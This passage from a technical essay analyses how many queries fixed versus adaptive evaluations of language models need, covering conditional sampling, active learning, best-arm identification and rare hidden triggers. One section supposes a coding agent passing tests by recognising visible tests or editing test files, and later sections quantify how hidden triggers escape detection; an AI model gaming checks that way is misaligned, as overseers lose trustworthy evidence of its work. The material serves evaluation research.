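A language model's responses are also random. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, treat the answer to a prompt as a draw from a response distribution and ask whether two prompts have the same distribution. Their "no difference" hypothesis includes rewordings irrelevant to the meaning. Das and Gupta likewise give each model a response distribution for every evaluation. The conditional-query model also requires their fresh-context assumption, because repeated queries would otherwise not be independent draws.

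Restricting the response to a named set S is harder. For single-token responses, an evaluator who controls the sampling step can set the probability of every token outside S to zero and rescale the rest, which is exactly a conditional query. For longer responses, removing forbidden tokens one at a time gives the wrong proportions. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time, and continues to an answer in S 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The two allowed answers then have probabilities of 0.9% and 9%, so a true conditional query returns the one starting with B 91% of the time. Filtering token by token doesn't change the choice between A and B, so it returns that answer only 10% of the time.

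With black-box access, an evaluator can sample repeatedly and discard responses until one falls in S. This gives the right distribution but takes 1/p(S) samples on average, or 1,000 for a set with a probability of 0.1%. The method can't beat the lower bounds for ordinary sampling, because it uses only ordinary samples.

An evaluator can also list the allowed answers in the prompt and ask the model to choose one, but this creates a new prompt with its own response distribution. The conditional-query model requires the odds between two answers to be the same on every list that includes both, which economists call the Luce choice rule. The evaluator can check this by putting the same two answers on several lists, in different orders, and if the odds change, the theorems don't apply.

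The fit is better if an outcome is a prompt and its response, and p is the distribution of these pairs in actual use. Giving the model a particular prompt is then a conditional query on the set of all pairs with that prompt. The evaluator can easily restrict the prompts this way, but restricting the responses is as hard as before. A log of past conversations allows both, since the evaluator can filter it by any recorded feature and draw a random match. However, the answers then describe the model's past use, not what it would do on prompts nobody has tried.

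### Which questions have an answer

*Hypothesis Testing with Conditional Queries* (2026) studies the choice between fixed and adaptive evaluation in the conditional-query model, for a finite set of N outcomes. It starts from pairs of distribution classes, which are sets of distributions that share some property. For example, one class might contain every distribution in which the AI system refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests, and the other every distribution in which it refuses at most 95%. The evaluator knows that p belongs to one of the two classes and has to find out which.

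An elementary argument, separate from that paper, shows that adaptation never affects whether an evaluator can tell the two classes apart with a bounded number of queries. Each distribution determines one response distribution for every nonempty set S. Suppose that, for some η > 0, every member of one class differs from every member of the other by at least η on at least one set. A fixed battery can then query every set often enough to estimate each response distribution to within η/3. If the estimates are that accurate, only the correct class has a member that fits them all to within η/3. If there is no such η, then for every η > 0 the two classes contain a pair of distributions that differ by less than η on every set. After q queries, their transcript distributions differ by less than qη, even if the evaluator chose the queries adaptively. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no fixed q is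 enough.

The argument shows that adaptation can't make an impossible question answerable. But the fixed battery it uses is enormous, since even 20 outcomes give 1,048,575 sets to query, so we learn little from it about how many queries adaptation might save.

Conditional queries can answer some questions that ordinary samples cannot. Suppose a model rarely discusses some topic and, when it does, gives answer a nine times as often as answer b, while a rival hypothesis reverses those odds. If the topic can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of ordinary samples is sure to include it often enough to tell which hypothesis is right. Five conditional queries on the set {a, b}, decided by majority, identify the right one more than 99% of the time. But the evaluator has to know which two answers to name, and for hidden behaviour, finding them may be the whole difficulty.

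### The known gaps

The table gives the number of queries needed for each of four questions, leaving out constant factors and smaller logarithmic factors. The first three rows follow Kamath's comparison, and the last comes from *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Ordinary samples | Fixed conditional queries | Adaptive conditional queries |
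|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity: are all outcomes equally likely? | √N/ε² | at least log N + 1/ε², at most log N/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Identity: does p equal a known distribution? | √N/ε² | at least log N + 1/ε², at most log N/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Equivalence: are two unknown distributions equal? | the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε² | log N/ε² | at least log log N + 1/ε², at most log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ |
| Learning: what is the whole distribution, to within ε? | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |

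For a fixed ε, the gap between fixed and adaptive tests grows without limit as N increases for the first three questions. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018) proved in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* that even a fixed test of uniformity needs on the order of log N queries, whereas adaptive tests of uniformity and identity need a number that doesn't depend on N.

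At ordinary sizes, the proven gaps are smaller than this suggests. With N = 2^20 (about a million outcomes) and ε = 0.1, the formulas for uniformity give 100 adaptive queries and between 120 and 2,000 fixed ones. For equivalence, the fixed formula gives 2,000, while the adaptive upper bound is about 100,000 because 1/ε⁵ is large. An adaptive evaluator could use the fixed method, so adaptation doesn't hurt, but the formulas don't show whether it helps much here. These figures omit constants, so they compare growth rates and don't indicate how many queries an actual test would need.

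Free text has far more outcomes, about 2^1,561 for the 100-token responses in the earlier decision-tree example. With ε = 0.3, the formulas for equivalence give about 17,000 fixed queries and about 450 adaptive ones. So adaptation gains the most when the outcome set is huge and the differences are coarse. These are also the cases where true conditional queries to a language model are hardest to carry out.

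Kamath's fixed bound for equivalence replaced an earlier one of log¹² N/ε², which he attributes to himself and Tzamos. For N = 2^20, log¹² N is about 4 × 10^15, so the earlier bound was far worse than that of ordinary sampling. Kamath developed the new algorithm and its analysis with an AI model, whose output at first did not credit ideas to earlier papers. He says he corrected this as best he could and takes full responsibility for the result. Independent checking would be valuable, as it would for He's MAX-CUT bounds.

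#### Why learning gains nothing

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that learning the whole distribution takes on the order of N/ε² queries, even if the evaluator can query any set and choose adaptively. Ordinary sampling, which is a fixed battery because it queries the full set every time, takes the same order of queries.

An information count like the one for overlapping environments explains the lower bound. If the N outcomes form N/2 pairs, and one outcome in each pair is more likely than the other by a relative amount of order ε, then learning the distribution means finding which outcome is more likely in most of the pairs. This takes about N bits, and each response again provides only about ε² bits, so learning requires on the order of N/ε² queries, or about 100 million for N = 2^20 and ε = 0.1.

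If an evaluator needs only the list of probabilities, and not which outcome each one belongs to, the number of queries falls to a power of log N, as Kleinberg and colleagues note from earlier work. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2026) gives an upper bound of about log N · log log N, times a power of 1/ε, for testing by learning when the property depends only on this list, and a lower bound of order log N.

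### Comparing a drawn outcome with a random one

An adaptive test of uniformity can use a number of queries that doesn't depend on N, the number of outcomes, because a single draw can turn up an outcome that is more likely than it would be under the uniform distribution. Suppose there are 2^20 outcomes, and 1,024 of them hold 10% of the probability, split equally, but the evaluator doesn't know which ones. The rest share the other 90% equally. Each of the 1,024 heavy outcomes is then about 114 times as likely as each light one, and the distribution is about 0.1 away from uniform.

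1. Draw 50 ordinary samples. Each has a 10% chance of being heavy, so the evaluator gets at least one heavy outcome with a probability of more than 99%.
2. For each drawn outcome x, pick another outcome y uniformly at random from the full list. It is almost certainly light, because only one outcome in 1,024 is heavy.
3. Query the pair {x, y} 20 times. If p is uniform, x comes back about ten times. If x is heavy and y is light, x comes back 99% of the time.
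4. Report that p is not uniform if, for any pair, x comes back at least 19 times out of 20.

This takes 1,050 queries. It detects the uneven distribution about 99% of the time and raises a false alarm on a uniform one about 0.1% of the time. The evaluator cannot write down the pairs in step 3 before seeing the draws in step 1.

A fixed battery could use randomly chosen pairs of outcomes. About one such pair in 500 contains a heavy outcome, so the evaluator needs about 1,500 pairs to include one with 95% probability. At 20 queries per pair, that is about 30,000 queries. If 64 outcomes held the extra 10%, the fixed battery would need about 16 times as many pairs, while the adaptive method would still need only 50 draws.

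The idea works for any distribution p that is at least ε away from uniform. An outcome is heavy if its probability under p is above 1/N. The heavy outcomes together have at least ε more probability under p than under the uniform distribution, so a sample from p is heavy with probability at least ε. By the same reasoning, an outcome chosen uniformly has a probability of at least ε of not being heavy. So, whatever N is, there is a probability of at least ε² that the sample from p is heavy and the uniformly chosen outcome is not.

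Some of these differences may be small and take many repetitions to detect. An evaluator can test many pairs with few repetitions each to catch large differences, and fewer pairs with more repetitions to catch small ones. Canonne, Ron and Servedio's method, which queries only pairs, needs about 1/ε² queries in total, and no method can improve on that order.

Identity testing extends this from the uniform distribution to any known reference. After drawing an outcome, the evaluator can look up its probability under the reference and compare it with a set that has similar probability there. If the outcome appears too often or too rarely in the comparison, p differs from the reference.

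### Finding an unknown scale

A fixed battery can also query sets larger than pairs. In the example with 1,024 heavy outcomes, suppose the evaluator builds a set by including each of the 2^20 outcomes with probability 1/1,024. The set has about 1,024 members, and on average one of them is heavy. If exactly one is heavy, about 10% of queries on the set return it, or about five in 50. Under a uniform distribution, 50 queries would return any given member about 0.05 times on average. The evaluator can therefore recognise the heavy outcome by its repetitions, without knowing in advance which outcome it is.

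The set has to be large enough to contain a heavy outcome but small enough for that outcome to appear repeatedly in the responses. A random set of 16 outcomes contains a heavy one less than 2% of the time. A set of 32,768 outcomes contains about 32 heavy ones, but each appears in only 0.3% of the responses, so 50 queries will rarely show any one of them more than once. The right size depends on how many heavy outcomes there are and how heavy they are, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. A fixed battery therefore has to include sets of every scale. If each scale is twice the one before, there are log N scales, or 20 for N = 2^20.

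An adaptive evaluator can use binary search to search for the scale. As a simple example, suppose p is uniform over an unknown set D of outcomes and zero elsewhere, and the size of D is one of 2^1, 2^2, ..., 2^20.

1. Draw one ordinary sample x, which must belong to D.
2. Build a random set S that includes each outcome with probability 1/2^10, and query S together with x. Repeat this with several fresh random sets.
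3. If D has 2^15 members, about 32 of them fall in S, and x comes back only about 3% of the time. If D has 2^5 members, S usually contains none of them, and x comes back about 98% of the time.
4. A low share for x indicates that D has more than 2^10 members, and a high share that it has fewer. Repeat the test with a scale in the middle of the remaining range.

Each step halves the number of possible scales, so at most five steps reduce 20 scales to one, and at most 11 steps reduce the 1,561 scales for the 100-token responses above. When D lies close to the boundary between two scales, a step may keep the wrong half, but the later steps then lead to a neighbouring scale. Each step uses several queries, and the number depends on the chance of failure that the evaluator accepts.

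Acharya and colleagues studied the related problem of estimating the number of possible outcomes to within a constant factor. An adaptive evaluation can do this with a number of queries that is a power of log log N, while a fixed battery needs a power of log N.

#### Why no fixed battery can skip scales

Kamath's proof of a lower bound for equivalence testing relies on the scale being unknown. He constructs two distributions, p and q, over the same random set D of possible outcomes, whose size is a random power of two. In one case, p and q are both uniform over D. In the other, p multiplies the uniform probability by 1 + ε for half the members of D and by 1 − ε for the other half, and q does the reverse.

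A query on S is useful only if S contains a few members of D. If S contains none or one, the responses follow the same distribution in both cases. If it contains many, the tilts are spread over so many outcomes that a response carries little information about them. For any given S, the overlap with D is the right size for only a few of the log N possible sizes of D.

Averaged over the sizes of D, each fixed query therefore increases the distance between the transcript distributions by at most about ε²/log N, so a fixed battery needs on the order of log N/ε² queries to distinguish the two cases reliably. An adaptive evaluator avoids the factor of log N by first finding the size of D and then using the remaining queries at the right scale.

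### What one extra round achieves

The method of comparing a drawn outcome with a random one needs only two rounds, one for the draws and one for the comparisons. Kamath observes that an identity test by Falahatgar and colleagues also fits into two rounds and uses about 1/ε² queries. So for uniformity and identity, a single round after the first is enough to remove the dependence on N. (Papers on this subject often count only the extra rounds, so what they call one round of adaptivity is two rounds in the terms used here.)

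In equivalence testing, neither distribution is known. Falahatgar and colleagues' fully adaptive method, as Kamath describes it, begins by drawing a few outcomes from an even mixture of p and q. If the distributions are far apart, at least one of these outcomes is likely to show the difference when compared with less likely outcomes. For that comparison, the evaluator needs a random set in which the drawn outcome is the most likely member and about as probable as the rest combined. The right inclusion probability is the drawn outcome's probability divided by the total probability of all less likely outcomes. The evaluator can calculate this ratio from the reference distribution in an identity test but must search for it here, which is the problem of the unknown scale again.

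Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence Testing*, studied how much of the adaptive saving remains when an evaluator sends queries in parallel. Their method uses two rounds and on the order of log N queries, up to smaller factors. The best fixed method known at the time needed log¹² N queries, so the second round appeared to reduce the number greatly.

Kamath's method achieves the same order, log N, in one round. It reverses the steps of the adaptive method, which draws an outcome and then looks for the right inclusion probability. Kamath's method picks inclusion probabilities at random, builds a set with each, and samples both distributions on every set. It then checks whether any outcome came back significantly more often from one distribution than from the other, relative to how common that outcome is. Measuring relative differences helps with rare outcomes, for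 which the absolute difference is always small. The method also tries more sets when it looks for large differences, because each of those checks takes few samples.

As a result, the number of queries needed by the best known two-round method for equivalence grows with N at least as fast as the number needed by the best fixed battery. Full adaptation reduces log N to log log N, but Kamath leaves open how many rounds that takes.

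### When the evaluator can name only some sets

In the results so far, except those on pairs, the evaluator could query any set of outcomes. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* gives a method that, with this freedom, estimates the probabilities of individual outcomes using on the order of log log N queries. Known lower bounds imply that no method can achieve this rate under several common restrictions on the sets. Evaluators of language models often face restrictions too, so they shouldn't assume that the results in the table's adaptive column still hold.

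Kleinberg and colleagues study learning when only certain sets are available. They have in mind data providers that each cover part of a field, and they mention a vocabulary of tokens as one possible set of outcomes. The learner can choose adaptively among the available sets but can't restrict them further.

A limit on the number of queries can hold for every distribution only if every two outcomes appear together in at least one available set. Suppose x and y never appear together and can be compared only through a third outcome z, using the sets {x, z} and {y, z}. If z has a probability of 0.1% and x and y share the rest about equally, a query to either set returns z about once in 500 times. The comparison takes more queries the rarer z is, with no upper limit if z can be arbitrarily rare.

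Even when every two outcomes appear together in some available set, learning can take on the order of N²/ε² queries, N times as many as with full access. In Kleinberg and colleagues' worst case, every available set contains the same very common outcome and only a few others, so nearly every response is the common one. An evaluator could face a similar problem with a model that can refuse any prompt. If refusals make up half of all responses and 1,000 other answers share the other half equally, a query to a set containing the refusal and two of those answers returns the refusal 99.8% of the time. Choosing among such sets adaptively can't prevent this, because they all include the refusal. When every pair of outcomes can be queried on its own, about N/ε² queries are again enough, because the evaluator can compare two answers without the refusal.

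## Proofs that choosing tests one after another saves many queries

Adaptive methods for conditional queries save the most when early responses reveal the right scale for later queries. Adaptive choice also helps in other testing problems when an early response changes which test is worth running next. The saving can be exponential, but a small change to the problem often removes it.

### Searching along an ordered scale

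If the level in the 1,023-test example could be any point between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced fixed tests would locate it to within 1/11 of the range, while ten adaptive tests, each halving the remaining range, would locate it to within 1/1,024. Locating the level to within a width w takes about 1/w fixed tests or about log₂(1/w) adaptive ones.

Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), studied how widely this exponential gain holds. In active learning, an algorithm learns to sort inputs into two classes while requesting as few labels as possible. For an evaluator, a label is a pass or a fail, and the aim is to predict the model's result correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs. If the inputs lie on a line and the model passes everything up to some point and fails everything beyond it, random sampling needs about 1/ε labels and binary search about log(1/ε).

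#### Misleading answers

Dasgupta's analysis assumes that every label is correct, but occasional errors reduce the gain only slightly. Suppose each response from the model with 1,024 possible levels has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. If the evaluator repeats each step of the search seven times and follows the majority, the search takes 70 queries. Each step goes wrong about 0.3% of the time, and the whole search at most 2.7% of the time. A fixed battery that repeats all 1,023 tests five times takes 5,115 queries and gives the wrong level about 2% of the time. If the model always answers the same item in the same way, both methods need several items at each difficulty instead of repeats.

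The gain shrinks much more if the chance of passing falls gradually as tests get harder. In item response theory without guessing, one response gives α²P(1 − P) units of information about the ability θ, where P is the chance of passing and α is the item's discrimination. The standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With α = 2, an item whose difficulty matches θ gives 1 unit, so an adaptive evaluator who has roughly located θ needs about 25 queries for a standard error of 0.2. A fixed battery spread evenly over difficulties from −3 to 3 gives about a third of a unit per query for a model with ability near the middle of that range, so it needs about 75. Halving the error takes four times as many queries with either method, so the adaptive evaluator still needs a third as many at any precision, and the gain is exponential again only if the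 chance of passing falls very steeply with difficulty.

#### Failures in the middle of the scale

The gain can also disappear even when every test result is accurate. Suppose a model passes every prompt except those in one band of lengths, and the evaluator doesn't know where the band lies. If the band contains 0.1% of the prompts, there are 1,000 separate places it could be, and a pass rules out only one of them. As Dasgupta shows for this kind of problem, the evaluator has to test about half of these places to have an even chance of finding the band, whether or not it adapts.

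Wide bands are much easier to locate. An evaluator can test random prompts until it has seen both a pass and a fail, and then find the two edges of the band by binary search. If the band contains 20% of the prompts, finding the first failure takes five tests on average. Locating each edge to within 1/1,024 of the range takes ten more, for a total of about 25 tests.

Dasgupta turns this difference into a general measure, based on the pairs of possible models that disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. A test result removes a pair if it rules out at least one of the two models, and a good test removes a large fraction ρ of the pairs whether the result is a pass or a fail. If inputs that good are too rare to find, some models take at least 1/ρ queries to learn. If they are common enough, a general method needs about d/ρ queries, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how varied the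 possible models are (their VC dimension). For a single threshold, ρ is ½, but for narrow bands it can be as low as ε, because a pass rules out only the band that contains the tested prompt.

A second kind of input can restore the gain. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a small share τ of the available inputs comes from a separate source, on which even the models that are hardest to learn pass half and fail half. The evaluator uses binary search on these inputs to find where to look among the ordinary ones, and the total number of queries returns to the order of log(1/ε). The evaluator must first collect on the order of 1/τ inputs to get any from the separate source, but doesn't have to run most of them.

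The narrow bands are a problem because the boundary between passes and fails can cut off a tiny share of the inputs, which a flat boundary through the centre of the data cannot do. Balcan and Long (2012) proved an exponential gain for flat boundaries through the origin when the inputs follow a nearly log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution, in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*.

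### Questions that point to other questions

In a threshold search, every response directly narrows down the answer, but in other problems some responses are useful only because they show what to ask next. Suppose ten yes/no answers, read as a binary number, identify which of 1,024 further questions the evaluator wants answered. An adaptive evaluation needs 11 queries, while a fixed battery needs 1,034 because it must include every further question that could be the right one.

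The gap remains even if some errors are allowed. A fixed battery with a share s of the further questions includes the right one with probability s. Otherwise its answer is a guess, so it is correct with probability s + (1 − s)/2 overall. To be correct two thirds of the time, it needs 342 of the further questions, or 352 queries in total.

Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model*, give an example in which the pointer is a position. A valid string is a palindrome (a sequence that reads the same in both directions) of 0s and 1s followed by a palindrome of 2s and 3s. The tester must distinguish valid strings from strings that are far from valid.

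1. An adaptive tester finds the border between the two parts by binary search. For a string of a million positions, this takes about 20 queries.
2. It then picks random positions and compares each with its mirror image. If at least 5% of the positions break the pattern, 22 comparisons reveal this with a probability above 2/3.

The total is 64 queries. A fixed battery cannot use the border to decide which positions to compare, so it needs on the order of √n queries for n positions, or about 1,000 here, ignoring constant factors. The large gap depends on the order of the positions. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if shuffling the positions would not change the right answer, a fixed battery needs at most about the square of the number of queries an adaptive method needs.

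#### When the pointer is an agent's strategy

The same structure can arise when the system under test is an agent. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. It might repair the program, write code that recognises the visible tests, or edit the test files. If it wrote code that recognises the tests, the evaluator learns most from running the program on new inputs. If it edited the test files, the evaluator may learn more from a task in which those files are read-only.

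Suppose the agent makes four such decisions in a row, with three options each time, and the most revealing next task depends on all its earlier choices. An evaluator who chooses each task after seeing the agent's earlier choices gives it five tasks. A fixed battery has to contain a task for every point the agent might reach, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 tasks.

The saving disappears if a single task can reveal all the strategies. Complete logs of the agent's file changes, for example, may make separate follow-ups unnecessary. The saving also requires the agent's choices to be stable from run to run. If it starts each task from a fresh context and repeats its earlier choice only 40% of the time, most follow-ups will examine a strategy that it isn't using.

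### Finding the worst of many categories

An evaluator may want to find which category of request makes a model fail most often. Statisticians call this best-arm identification because they describe each option as the arm of a slot machine with an unknown payout. Here the "best" arm is the category with the highest failure rate.

Suppose there are 100 categories. The worst has a failure rate of 70%, the second worst has 65%, and the other 98 have 30%. The average of n pass/fail results has a random error of order 1/√n, so detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries per category. That is about 400 queries for the second-worst category, where Δ = 0.05, and about 6 for each of the other 98, where Δ = 0.4.

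A fixed battery doesn't know which categories will be close, so it has to give all 100 of them 400 queries each, or 40,000 in total. An adaptive evaluator can drop a category as soon as it is clearly not the worst. The worst category and its rival then take 400 queries each, and the other 98 take about 610 together, for a total of about 1,400. In general, an evaluator who eliminates categories needs a number of queries of the order of

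Σ 1/Δᵢ², summed over all categories i,

where Δᵢ is the difference between category i and the worst one. For the worst category itself, Δᵢ is the difference from its closest rival.

As long as the failure rates are not close to 0 or 1, no method can do much better than this sum. Suppose an evaluator gives category i far fewer than 1/Δᵢ² queries. The responses from that category would look almost the same if its failure rate were slightly more than Δᵢ higher, which would make it the worst. The evaluator therefore can't reliably identify the worst category in both situations.

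These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which reduce the saving. To keep the chance of error at most 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,199 queries per category with an equal split, or 119,900 in total. An evaluator who knows there is only one close rival can give each category 58 queries, keep the two with the most failures, and give each of those 1,288 more. This takes 8,376 queries, about a fourteenth as many.

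Most of the gain disappears when the gaps are equal. If all 99 rivals have a failure rate of 65%, no category is easy to drop, so the sum is 100 × 400 = 40,000, the same as for the fixed battery. For an error chance of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality now gives 303,700 queries for an equal split. A two-round plan that keeps the ten categories with the most failures after the first round needs 262,850, only 13% fewer.

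Adaptation can also be unnecessary if the evaluator already knows which two categories are close, perhaps from testing an earlier version of the model. A fixed battery can then concentrate on those two. The evaluator also learns little about the categories that elimination drops. With 58 queries, the standard error of a category's failure rate can be as large as 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,199 queries.

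### Recognising one of many known models

When the number of queries is set in advance, choosing tests adaptively gains at most a constant factor in telling two known models apart. With more candidates, the best test can change as some of them become unlikely. Chernoff studied this problem in 1959. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) distinguishes the savings due to stopping early from those due to choosing tests adaptively.

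Their formulas describe the number of queries when the allowed error chance δ is very small. Let D(i, j; a) be the average evidence for candidate i over candidate j that one use of test a provides if i is the true model. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their response distributions. If the evaluator uses test a for a share λₐ of the queries, the evidence against the closest rival of i grows per query by

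R(i, λ) = the smallest value, over all j ≠ i, of Σ λₐ · D(i, j; a), summed over all tests a.

An evaluator with a stopping rule then needs about ln(1/δ)/R(i, λ) queries. Without adaptive choice, the same mix λ has to work for every candidate, while an adaptive evaluator can switch to the best mix for whichever candidate currently looks most likely.

For example, suppose there are ten candidates, and each has a signature test that it passes 90% of the time and the others pass 10% of the time. Repeating the true model's signature test gives 1.76 units of evidence per query. An equal mix of all ten tests gives 0.35, because only two tests separate any two candidates. For an error chance of one in a million, the formulas give about 8 queries with adaptive choice and 39 with the equal mix.

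The formulas leave out the early queries that an adaptive evaluator needs to find a likely candidate. The number of these queries does not grow as δ falls, so they hardly matter as δ approaches zero. At an error chance of 5%, however, they would be a large part of the evaluation, and the saving would be smaller.

Naghshvar and Javidi prove that the gain from choosing tests adaptively becomes insignificant if one test is the most informative whatever the evaluator currently believes. This could happen if one open-ended prompt brought out a distinctive style in every candidate. Stopping early still reduces the number of queries by a constant factor. With a stopping rule, adaptive choice can help even with only two candidates, if the test that best confirms one differs from the test that best confirms the other.

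#### Building the tests first

Das and Gupta apply the framework of Naghshvar and Javidi's *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) to language models and also ask which tests to build. They pose this as a weighted set cover problem in which the elements are pairs of candidates. Each available module of tests has a cost and covers the pairs it separates by at least η.

Their tournament needs only one duel per new candidate. Duels before the true model enters cannot cause an error, and after that the true model only has to win its own duels. So in the earlier example with ten candidates, nine duels of 167 queries each are enough.

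The fivefold saving in that example depends on a separate test for each of the 45 pairs. If pairs can share tests, a fixed battery may need fewer queries than the tournament. Four pass/fail tests allow 16 patterns of high and low pass rates, enough to give each of the ten candidates its own. If the high and low rates are 25 percentage points apart, the tests separate every pair by η = 0.5. The evaluator can run each test 167 times and use the same 668 responses to decide all the duels, with the same error bound. The tournament takes 1,503 queries if every duel uses fresh responses, so it needs fewer than the fixed battery only if more than nine tests are needed to separate all the pairs.

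Both methods require the candidates' response frequencies. Das and Gupta estimate them from calibration samples, but need a very large number of samples for a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator has ten candidates and 100 possible pass/fail tests, and wants to keep every pair separated by at least 0.7 and reject every pair separated by less than 0.5. For a 5% chance of failure, Das and Gupta's formula requires 5,395 responses from each candidate to each test, or about 5.4 million in total. The evaluator can reuse these responses for later identifications.

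### How much a few rounds recover

In some problems, two rounds already give most of the saving of a fully adaptive evaluation.

| Problem | One round | Two rounds | Fully adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find one of 1,024 levels | 1,023 | 62 | 10 |
| Follow a pointer to one of 1,024 questions | 1,034 | 11 | 11 |
| Find the worst of 100 categories, with one close rival (before constants and logarithms) | 40,000 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |

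For the 1,024 levels, a third round reduces the number of queries from 62 to 28, and a fourth reduces it to 19. The two-round figure for the worst category assumes that the evaluator knows how large the gaps are. An evaluator that doesn't know this can look for gaps of 0.4 in the first round and halve the target in each later round, reaching 0.05 in the fourth round after about 1,700 queries in the same units.

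Other problems need every round to keep the number of queries small. Canonne and Gur extend the pointer example to a chain in a list of n entries. Each entry gives the position of the next one to read, and the evaluator wants to know whether the last value is even. A chain of r lookups takes r queries in r rounds. With one fewer round, any method needs at least on the order of n/(r² log n) queries, as long as the chain is short compared with the list. For a chain of fixed length, removing one round therefore raises the number of queries from a constant to almost the length of the list.

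In the proof, two people each hold half the list and follow the chain by exchanging messages. When the chain alternates between the halves, each message can take them only one step further. A theorem by Nisan and Wigderson shows that if the two people exchange too few messages, they have to send each other a large part of the list.

Canonne and Gur find a similar effect in a more natural problem, testing whether a network is free of loops of a given length. Each query names a point and returns its neighbours, which are limited in number. For loops of seven points, a test with four rounds can use a number of queries that doesn't depend on the size of the network, because each round can extend a path at both ends. A test with three rounds needs at least on the order of √n queries for a network of n points.

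Removing one round from an evaluation that has many can add relatively few queries. For yes/no queries, an evaluator can turn q queries in k + 1 rounds into at most q · (1 + 2^(q/k)) queries in k rounds. On any path through the evaluation, at least one round before the last has no more than q/k queries, and the evaluator can send that round together with every batch that might follow it. For example, 20 queries in 11 rounds become at most 100 queries in ten. If the 20 queries are in only two rounds, the formula gives about 21 million queries for one round, which is more than asking every question in the decision tree. Repeating an evaluation to reduce its chance of error requires no extra rounds, because the copies can run in parallel.

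### Goals with diminishing returns

When an evaluation aims to find as many different failures as possible with a fixed number of tests, choosing the tests adaptively often improves the result by only a constant factor.

Suppose a model has 100 types of failure. The evaluator can aim a test at any type, and each test shows that failure 10% of the time, independently of the others. With 1,000 tests, a fixed battery can give ten to each type and find about 65 types on average. An adaptive evaluator stops testing a type once the failure has appeared and spends the remaining tests on the others. It finds about 96 types on average, or about 1.5 times as many.

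For problems of this form, the ratio is at most about 1.58. Let p be the chance that one test shows a given failure, and let T be the average number of tests the adaptive evaluator runs for it. The evaluator finds the failure with probability x = pT. A fixed battery with T tests for that failure finds it with probability at least 1 − e^(−x). For x between 0 and 1, this is at least 63% of x, ignoring the rounding of T to a whole number.

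The gap is larger when measured in queries instead of failures found. To find 96 of the 100 types on average, a fixed battery needs 31 tests per type, or 3,100 in total, about three times as many as the adaptive evaluator. This factor grows as the evaluator aims for a more complete list.

The general theory of such goals relies on adaptive submodularity, which means that a test's expected benefit never rises as the transcript grows. If extra tests also never reduce the value of what the evaluator has found, a greedy evaluator, who always runs the test with the highest expected benefit, achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan.

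To see why, let V be the expected value of the best plan with n tests and v the expected value the greedy evaluator has reached so far. Running the whole best plan from this point would add at least V − v on average, so the greedy evaluator's next test adds at least (V − v)/n on average. Each test removes at least 1/n of the remaining difference, so after n tests less than 1/e, or 37%, of the original difference is left. This guarantee compares the greedy rule with the best adaptive plan. The limit of 1.58 on the ratio between adaptive and fixed evaluations also relies on the tests being independent.

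Pointers, which are tests whose answers show which later test to run, violate adaptive submodularity because they can raise the expected gain from that later test. Suppose ten answers reveal no failure but together identify which of 1,024 further tests will reveal one. They raise that test's chance of success from about 0.1% to 100%. An adaptive evaluator therefore always finds the failure with 11 queries, while a fixed battery of the same size finds it only about 1% of the time.

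## Proofs that rare hidden behaviour defeats both

A pointer saves queries because earlier answers show which later test will reveal the failure. If no answer hints at where a failure lies, choosing tests adaptively can't help find it, and the number of queries needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

Suppose a fraction ε of all inputs contain a trigger. A random query misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). This probability falls to 5% when n is ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. For ε = 0.001, the evaluator needs about 3,000 queries to find the trigger with 95% probability and about 4,600 to find it with 99% probability.

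As with shuffled benchmark items, an adaptive evaluator can do no better than a fixed battery at finding a hidden trigger if normal responses contain no hint of where it is. Until the first hit, the transcript is the same wherever the trigger is. Once any random choices are fixed, the rule for choosing the next query therefore produces a single list of queries that the evaluator could have written in advance. The adaptive evaluation finds the trigger only if that list contains a trigger input, and a fixed battery with the same list finds it in exactly the same cases. Adaptation helps only after the first hit, for instance in finding out how far the trigger extends.

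The figure of 3/ε is exact, apart from rounding, if each untested input has probability ε of being a trigger regardless of earlier results. Other arrangements can take somewhat fewer queries. In the earlier example, where the band of failing prompt lengths could be in any of 1,000 places, testing 950 places finds it with 95% probability. But if every input is equally likely to be a trigger, n queries succeed with probability at most nε, so no list can reach 95% with fewer than 0.95/ε queries.

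### What a clean result rules out

The same calculation in reverse gives the rule of three. If n random tests produce no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, this limit is 0.1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such batteries.

Drug-safety staff use the rule for side effects that no participant in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their methods, warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't mean the drug can't cause it. Clean tests can be much weaker evidence of safety for language models, because the models are used so heavily. A model that answers a billion queries a day and fails on just under 0.1% of them fails almost a million times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one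 in a billion would take about 3 billion clean tests.

The rule also requires the tests to be random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. Three thousand prompts that an evaluator wrote by hand or chose adaptively may be better at finding failures, but they don't give this limit on the failure rate.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

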